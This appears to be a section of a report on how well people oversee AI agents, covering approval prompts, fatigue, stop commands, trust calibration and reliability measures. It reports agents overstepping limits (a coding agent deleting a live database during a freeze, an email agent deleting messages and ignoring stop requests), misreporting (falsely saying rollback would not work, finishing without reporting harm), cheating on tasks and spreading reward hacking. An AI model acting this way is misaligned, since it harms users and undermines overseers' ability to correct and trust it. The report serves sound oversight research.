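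People did better in several smaller studies. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent later asks to send report.csv, a file it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing where the file came from.

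With an ordinary prompt that briefly described the action, people stopped 45% of the unsafe requests. With the exact details of the action, they stopped 57%. Adding the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps raised this to 68%, and arranging the same facts to show how the steps were connected raised it to 76%, though the last difference could be due to chance. But with the fullest display, the median decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt, and people refused 14% of the safe requests instead of 8%.

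*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking finished work. An agent wrote code for 36 programmers, who did six tasks each. In two of the tasks, the code had a defect that the study's automatic tests didn't reveal, and the instructions warned that passing those tests didn't guarantee correct code. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects.

| Study | What people reviewed | How common the mistakes were | Share stopped |
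|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Single commands in a coding session | One planted command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code with a hidden defect | 2 tasks in 6, and 2 more with an obvious defect | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | A short description of each action | 6 requests in 12 | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | A plain-language description of each action | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |
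| Hossain and colleagues, fullest display | The action, the instruction and the relevant steps | 6 requests in 12 | 76% |

The catch rate was lowest where mistakes were rarest, which is consistent with the search experiments. But the studies also differed in their tasks, participants and session lengths, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from rarity. A company whose agent is usually right should expect a catch rate closer to the top of the table than to the bottom.

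Users' self-reports are a poor substitute for a test. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants missed 43 defects and gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of them. People in Yan's experiment reported similarly high control under all three permission designs, although the designs stopped between 40% and 60% of the unrequested actions.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as people answer many approval prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment is the most direct evidence of it with agents. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 agent users said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through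 automatically, and in 31 the prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do; some reports involved both problems. These reports can't show how often users catch mistakes, because people rarely report a mistake they stopped.

People may stop reading prompts because they have learned that nearly all of them are safe, and not only because they are tired, as the word "fatigue" suggests. A break should help with tiredness but do little to change what people expect. Seeing the agent fail should change their expectations, and Dissanayake and colleagues found some sign of this. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from six people. If the pattern holds, a demonstration that tests the override just after a visible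 mistake will make the override look much more effective than it is.

Fewer prompts would help with both fatigue and the learned expectation that there will be no mistakes, provided that only safe prompts were removed. Rest breaks would help only with fatigue. Planting occasional mistakes would help people who had stopped expecting them.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. A plan comes before the work starts, covers many actions and describes them in terms of the user's goal. This suggests that an agent should ask users to make fewer, larger decisions, such as reviewing one plan instead of fifty commands.

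Users' higher rejection rate for plans than for commands doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes in plans. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would reject only those 10 and approve 99%, and a user who rejects 30 may have stopped all 10 or none. People may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design or because reading it changed their minds about what they want. If plans need changing more often than commands do, users will reject more of them even if they read both with equal care.

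The two kinds of decision also come with different information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file edits give users the most information, while most approval prompts in real products show a single line with a raw command. Better prompts might therefore close part of the gap without reducing the number of decisions. But even careful readers can miss a flaw in a plan. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, about nine people in ten trusted some of the flawed plans.

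A fairer test would give everyone the same harmful step, such as deleting a shared folder. Half the users, chosen at random, would see it in a plan, and the other half would see it in a prompt. The researchers could then compare how many people stopped it in each group.

### What a 13.6% catch rate is worth

In the earlier email example, the agent was right 98% of the time, each correct message saved a minute, each error cost an hour and each prompt took three seconds. If people caught bad emails at the rate Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the value per message would be

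V = 0.98 − 0.02 × (1 − 0.136) × 60 − 0.05 = −0.11 minutes.

Over a thousand messages, a user who believes that the catch rate is 90% still expects to save 810 minutes but loses about 107.

| Catch rate | Value per message, in minutes |
|---|---|
| No prompts | −0.22 |
| 5%, as after 50 or more prompts | −0.21 |
| 13.6%, the overall rate | −0.11 |
| 17%, as early in a session | −0.07 |
| 22.5% | 0 |
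| 90%, as the user believes | 0.81 |

Late in a long session, the prompts save almost no net time. They save 0.06 minutes per message by stopping errors but take 0.05 minutes to answer.

Reading more carefully raises the catch rate but takes more time. With the catch rates and decision times that Hossain and colleagues measured, V would be 0.05 for the ordinary prompt and 0.14 for the fullest display. Both values fall to about zero once we subtract the benefit lost when people wrongly refuse good emails. Careful approval is hard to justify for routine messages that save a minute each, but it still makes sense for payments.

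### Stopping an agent that has already started

An approval step waits until the person decides, but a stop command has to work while the agent is acting. In posts reproduced in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Summer Yue wrote that she couldn't stop OpenClaw from her phone in February 2026 and had to run to her Mac mini, where she ended all the processes. Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) both report that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database lists only an attempted deletion.

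Yue noticed the problem and tried to intervene, so more attentive supervision wouldn't have been enough. Her messages depended on the agent responding to them, but she could end the processes without its response. She also wrote that weeks of success on a test inbox had made her overconfident. A test of a stop command should therefore use a realistic amount of data, run late in a long session and cover every device people expect to be able to stop the agent from.

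The test should also measure the time from when a mistake becomes visible to the agent's last harmful action. Suppose an agent wrongly deletes two emails a second. The user takes 20 seconds to notice and another 40 to reach the computer, and the agent halts one second later. By then it has deleted 122 emails. Making the agent halt instantly would save two of them, while a working stop button on the user's phone could save almost 80.

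In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised an agent by watching videos of it. Letting a video play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. This method shows everyone the same behaviour and can record when people disagree, but it can't test whether a real agent would have obeyed them.

### An undo that the user thought was missing

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing Replit's coding agent in July 2025 when it deleted the live database mentioned earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work.

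The agent was wrong about the rollback. The Stack found that, according to Replit's own documentation, a rollback also reversed database changes, and Lemkin later wrote, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that "the rollback did work". The freeze had failed as a guardrail, but the rollback had been available all along. For a time it didn't help Lemkin because he believed what the agent had told him about it.

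Besides checking that a rollback works, the company should let the agent delete some test data, then record how many users restore it without help and how long they take. The interface itself should display the available undo options, so that users don't have to rely on the agent to describe them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the approval prompt whether an action is recoverable, which would also help people see which prompts deserve the most attention.

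After the deletion, Replit's chief executive said the company was automatically separating test databases from live ones, improving rollback, and adding a mode in which the agent could only plan. The separation is a permission limit, so it protects users even if they never notice that anything is wrong.

### Is a weak override better than none?

A control that stops only one dangerous command in seven can still be useful, because without prompts, all the commands that the 143 testers refused would have gone ahead. In the email example, a 13.6% catch rate cuts the loss per message from 0.22 minutes to 0.11. Someone who will use the agent anyway is better off with the prompts, as long as the catch rate stays above about 4%.

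Approval prompts look weaker when compared with an automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, adding the testers' refusals to the automated check would have raised the number of dangerous commands stopped from 937 to 943. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to either control and another model graded the harm. Neither comparison included people with no control. Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. Willison found the case against constant prompts convincing but pointed out that the check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

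The stronger objection to a weak override is that it may attract people who would otherwise have avoided a bad agent. In the email example, prompts cut each user's loss roughly in half, so they reduce the total loss unless the number of users roughly doubles. In one of the forecasting experiments, letting people make adjustments raised use of the model from 47% to about 70%. If prompts had the same effect here, the total loss among 100 people with a thousand messages each would fall from about 10,300 minutes to 7,500. The weak override would still do more good than harm, but 23 people would lose time using an agent they would otherwise have avoided.

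This calculation assumes that people give the agent the same work with or without prompts. They might give it riskier tasks because they feel protected, but no experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people have prompts and then measured the risks they take. A related study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), found that only 8.6% of 303 people noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them, and that security warnings often increased their trust in it.

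A company could keep a weak approval prompt and tell users how often it fails. Someone who reads that people approved about six in seven dangerous commands may decide not to give the agent access to anything they can't restore.

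## Comparing trust with reliability

If users accept more of an agent's actions once they can see a control, they may have become better at telling good actions from bad ones, or they may just feel safer. A company can find out which by comparing users' decisions with a record of which actions were right, which it will have if it planted the mistakes itself.

### Four measures of acceptance

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured how people rely on AI advice. They define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. For an agent's actions, a company can measure:

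- the share of right actions that users accept
- the share of wrong actions that users accept, which is 100% minus the catch rate
- the difference between these shares, which is 100 points for a perfect judge and zero for someone who accepts everything
- the gap between the error rate that users expect and the one the company observes.

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 200 actions, of which 160 are right and 40 are wrong. One group of users sees the actions on an ordinary screen, and another sees the same actions with a visible control, such as a panel labeled "Safety check: on".

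| | Without the visible control | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted | 120 of 160 (75%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| Wrong actions accepted | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Difference between the shares | 35 points | 15 points |
| All actions accepted | 136 of 200 (68%) | 184 of 200 (92%) |
| Correct decisions | 144 of 200 (72%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

Acceptance rises from 68% to 92%, but users also accept twice as many wrong actions. The difference between the share of correct actions they accept and the share of wrong actions they accept falls from 35 percentage points to 15. A company that measures only acceptance would see this as a success.

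The share of correct decisions is also misleading. It rises from 72% to 80%, but someone who accepted all 200 actions without looking would also score 80%. Bansal and colleagues found the same problem in early experiments on explanations.

With the control, users accept 32 more right actions and 16 more wrong ones, so they are better off only if a mistake does less than twice as much harm as a right action does good. In the earlier email example, a right action saved a minute and a mistake wasted an hour, so the control would save 32 minutes and waste 960.

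### Better judgement or readier acceptance

The difference between the shares has a weakness, which is that it shrinks whenever people accept nearly everything, even if they can still tell good actions from bad. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the ability to judge from the readiness to say yes. Its measure of ability is

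d′ = z(share of right actions accepted) − z(share of wrong actions accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Without the control, d′ is 0.67 − (−0.25) = 0.93. With it, d′ is 1.64 − 0.84 = 0.80. The users' ability to judge has hardly changed, so the main effect of the control is to make them readier to accept. If it had improved their judgement, d′ would have risen.

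Forty wrong actions are also too few for a precise answer. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in wrong acceptances would be 20 to 60 percentage points, which is clear evidence of harm. The interval for the change in the difference would run from a fall of 41 points to a rise of 1. Both intervals would be wider if a few people made most of the decisions.

The fourth measure needs a survey question asking users how many mistakes they expect in 100 actions. The agent makes 20, with or without the control. If users without the control expect 15 and users with it expect 5, the control has widened the gap between expected and actual mistakes from 5 points to 15. The company should calculate the size of each person's gap before averaging. Otherwise, a user who expects no mistakes and another who expects 40 would average out to 20 and look perfectly calibrated.

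Some experiments on advice use a stricter measure. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to after first giving a different answer. This leaves out cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone. People who approve an agent's actions usually haven't made their own decision first. To use this measure, a company would have to ask some of them for one, such as who should receive an email, before showing them the agent's draft.

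Another test changes the agent instead of the screen. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. If a company replaces an agent that gets 5% of actions wrong with one that gets 20% wrong, and users still accept 92% of its actions, their trust hasn't changed with the agent's reliability.

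### A clearer display and more confident mistakes

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of this problem with a real agent. Twelve employees of a large technology firm reviewed answers from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and saw the usual log of steps and screenshots for all eight. For four of the answers, they also saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked to the relevant steps. A green tick marked each requirement that the agent had classed as met.

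People judged 73% of answers correctly with the usual log and 77% with the new display. Based on counts worked out from the published averages, they accepted 22 of 24 right answers with the usual log and all 24 with the new display. They accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each, so the small improvement came entirely from refusing fewer right answers.

When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 3.64 out of 7 with the usual log and 4.82 with the new display. The new display's ticks may have contributed, because they appeared even when the agent was wrong about having met a requirement. People who spotted a wrong answer did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. With only 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain. The confidence interval for the rise in confidence runs from almost nothing to 1.9 standard deviations.

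### Measuring the agent

A company also needs to know how much trust the agent deserves, which an average success rate only partly shows. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, then repeated the tests with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats. Their 12 measures cover consistency, robustness to such changes, predictability and safety. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability, which improved moderately in customer service and barely on the assistant tasks. Developers have since released stronger models.

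Consistency covers how an agent works as well as whether it succeeds. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. So a user who has seen an agent save a backup before editing a file can't assume it will save the backup first next time.

Predictability includes calibration, which is how well the agent's confidence scores match its success rate, and discrimination, which is whether it gives higher confidence to its successes than to its failures. An agent that gets 160 of 200 actions right and reports 80% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone decide which actions to check. Another agent might report 100% confidence in 120 actions and get them all right, then report 50% in the other 80 and get half of them right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a user who checks only those 80 actions will see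 all 40 mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but that discrimination on the assistant tasks had not.

For safety, they combine how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity).

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent with medium violations in 4% of tasks scores 0.98, and so does an agent with high-severity violations in 2%. A company might accept the first agent and refuse the second, so it should look at the frequency and severity of violations separately. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare disasters. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations in customer service, which supports keeping an approval prompt for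 payments. A language model judged the violations, so the counts may contain errors.

### A difference that the screen may not show

Two agents can have the same approval screen and behave very differently. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The average was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

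In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The person who requested the work would have seen more free space, as they would after an honest job.

The choice of model can matter a lot, as a rough calculation shows. In 1,000 runs like those in the test, the best model would cheat 8 times and the worst 628 times. A control that stopped 90% of cheats would still let through 63 from the worst model, almost eight times as many as the best model would commit with no control. If people caught cheats only as often as Anthropic's 1,053 testers refused dangerous commands, 543 of the worst model's cheats would get through.

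These rates come from scenarios designed to reveal cheating, so they don't predict how often an agent will cheat in a particular office. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. The rates are also imprecise. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so models with similar scores may not really differ. But imprecision of this size can't explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%, so a company that changes the model behind an agent should measure the agent's reliability again, even if nothing on the screen has changed.

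### What companies believe about their agents' limits

Companies can also misjudge how tightly they have restricted an agent. In a 2026 survey of 202 technology and security leaders, 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope, including 29% who reported a measurable impact on their organisation and 36% who had caught a near miss (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The research firm Enterprise Management Associates ran the survey for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents and so benefits if companies worry about them.

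The 65% is a share of companies, so a firm whose agent overstepped once in a million actions counts the same as one whose agent does so daily. The remaining third may also have missed some incidents. TechInformed describes them as reporting no "known" out-of-scope action, and 47% of all respondents had no reliable list of their agents. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions.

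The survey gives better evidence of misplaced confidence. Although 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% limited agents to the minimum access their work required. At least 61% were therefore confident without following this practice. Some of their agents may still have had suitable access, but these companies had not made sure of it.

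### Overtrust and taking more risk

UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes an experiment on overtrust in which a robot gave advice but did not act. Participants in a simulation of drone strikes had to avoid killing civilians. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time, but after the robot gave them unreliable advice, their final choices were right only about 50% of the time. The bad advice evidently misled them even though they cared about the outcome. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a strike, and interviews suggested that they took the decisions seriously.

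General attitudes may also matter. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports on experiments in which people solved puzzles with an AI assistant that sometimes made faulty suggestions. People who trusted technology more were more likely to follow the faulty suggestions, while people who enjoy thinking hard rejected more of them. The experiments only measured these traits, so they don't show that lowering someone's trust would improve their answers.

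People may also trust an agent most when they are least able to check it. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers described deferring to agents in unfamiliar areas. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," although he had reviewed every line and a log would have shown a complete human review.

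Requiring people to check an agent's work doesn't remove this trust. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a system for reviewing scientific literature that made users stop at checkpoints. After a short session, 22 of 63 people still reported high trust in AI summaries that nobody had checked. Their trust was self-reported, and the study doesn't show whether they would have skipped the checks if they could.

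Users might also give an agent riskier tasks because a control makes them feel protected, much as a driver might go faster in a car with better brakes. This is called risk compensation, and the experiments above don't test it.

A small increase in risk would cancel out a weak control. Suppose a control catches a fraction d of mistakes, and users respond by giving the agent tasks where mistakes do more harm. The benefit disappears once the average harm per mistake has risen by a factor of 1 / (1 − d). A 16% rise is enough if the control catches 13.6% of mistakes, while a control that catches 90% would require a tenfold rise. To measure this risk compensation, a company could randomly give half its users a visible control, offer everyone the same mix of low-stakes and high-stakes tasks, and record which tasks each group delegates to the agent.

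### Refusing a reliable agent

People also reject good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on AI advice, including skin cancer diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. When people's own answer differed from the AI's and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong and their own answer was correct, they switched 20% of the time. The difference is only 14 points, so they weren't good at telling which advice to follow.

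Most of the resulting errors came from people rejecting good advice. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI disagreed with the person and was right, and people rejected its answer in 14 of these. In about 13 of every 100, it disagreed and was wrong, and people accepted its answer in fewer than three. This count excludes cases in which the person and the AI made the same mistake.

People may resist advice more than they resist an agent's actions because taking advice means giving up an answer they have already reached. Someone looking at an approval prompt often has no answer of their own and can let the work continue with one click. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its users trust an agent too much. In the 200-action example, users without the visible control refused a quarter of the correct actions, so a control that made them accept more would have been useful if mistakes did little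 harm.

Berger and colleagues suggest having a person and an AI answer separately, with a second person deciding only when they disagree. In their data, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47% of the time when it was wrong. The method therefore works best when the AI is usually right, as it was in 77% of these cases. It also needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. A company could try it for large payments by having a clerk enter the payee and amount before seeing the agent's proposal, but the method would take too long for routine email.

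### Remedies and the evidence for them

Attempts to correct people's reliance on AI advice have a mixed record. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, seven studies reported that an intervention made reliance more appropriate, five that it made reliance worse, and six that it had no clear effect. Nearly all the participants were novices.

Telling users the agent's measured error rate is easy and honest, but a user who learns that 40 of 200 actions are wrong still doesn't know which 40. The rate is more useful for deciding whether to give the agent a type of task at all, particularly if the company reports separate rates for emails, payments and file edits. Even then, people may not act on it. Participants in the test-score experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues knew the model's average error, and most of those who couldn't adjust its forecasts still preferred their own.

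How a display presents the numbers may also matter. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) compared several ways of showing a model's confidence. People made better decisions when the researchers first corrected the scores to match the model's accuracy and then adjusted them for how people tend to misjudge probabilities. The study tested confidence in single predictions, not an agent's past error rate.

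A general warning to be sceptical gives people a reason to refuse more advice but, unlike specific information, doesn't help them choose which advice to refuse. Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify geometric shapes with help from an AI whose advice got worse during the experiment. TRR 318, the German research centre where they work, reports in *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* that urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

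Practice with mistakes has the most direct evidence from studies of people using agents. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers did three tasks, learned how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. They fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%). They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks more often led them to recognise the defect. Everyone received the feedback, so the improvement may have come partly from getting used to the tasks.

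Practice did not correct the programmers' confidence, however. On the tasks with hidden defects, average confidence was 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better sign of success than their confidence, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. A company could therefore treat it as a warning sign when someone approves work much faster than they usually do.

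The third remedy is to widen an agent's permissions only after it has a record of success. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial to real work, with higher minimums for agents that act without review. This advice, drawn from fields such as aviation, is sensible, but they did not test whether following it improves anyone's trust.

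A record without mistakes is good evidence of reliability only if it is long. After n actions without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 50 perfect emails, for example, it could still be about 6%. Without prompts, the email agent in the earlier example saves time only if it gets fewer than 1.64% of messages wrong, and showing this takes about 180 messages in a row without a mistake. An agent that gets 2% wrong would manage that only about 3% of the time.

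That calculation assumes somebody notices every mistake. If users notice only 13.6% of them, the same agent would have about a 61% chance of getting through 180 messages with no noticed mistakes. A long list of approvals is therefore weak evidence of reliability. The company should have someone carefully check a random sample of the agent's work and base its decision on the results.

An agent's track record also applies only to the conditions in which the agent earned it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents of a kind that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. An agent that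 has earned wider permissions by working alone should therefore lose them, at least for a trial period, when it starts sharing work with other agents.
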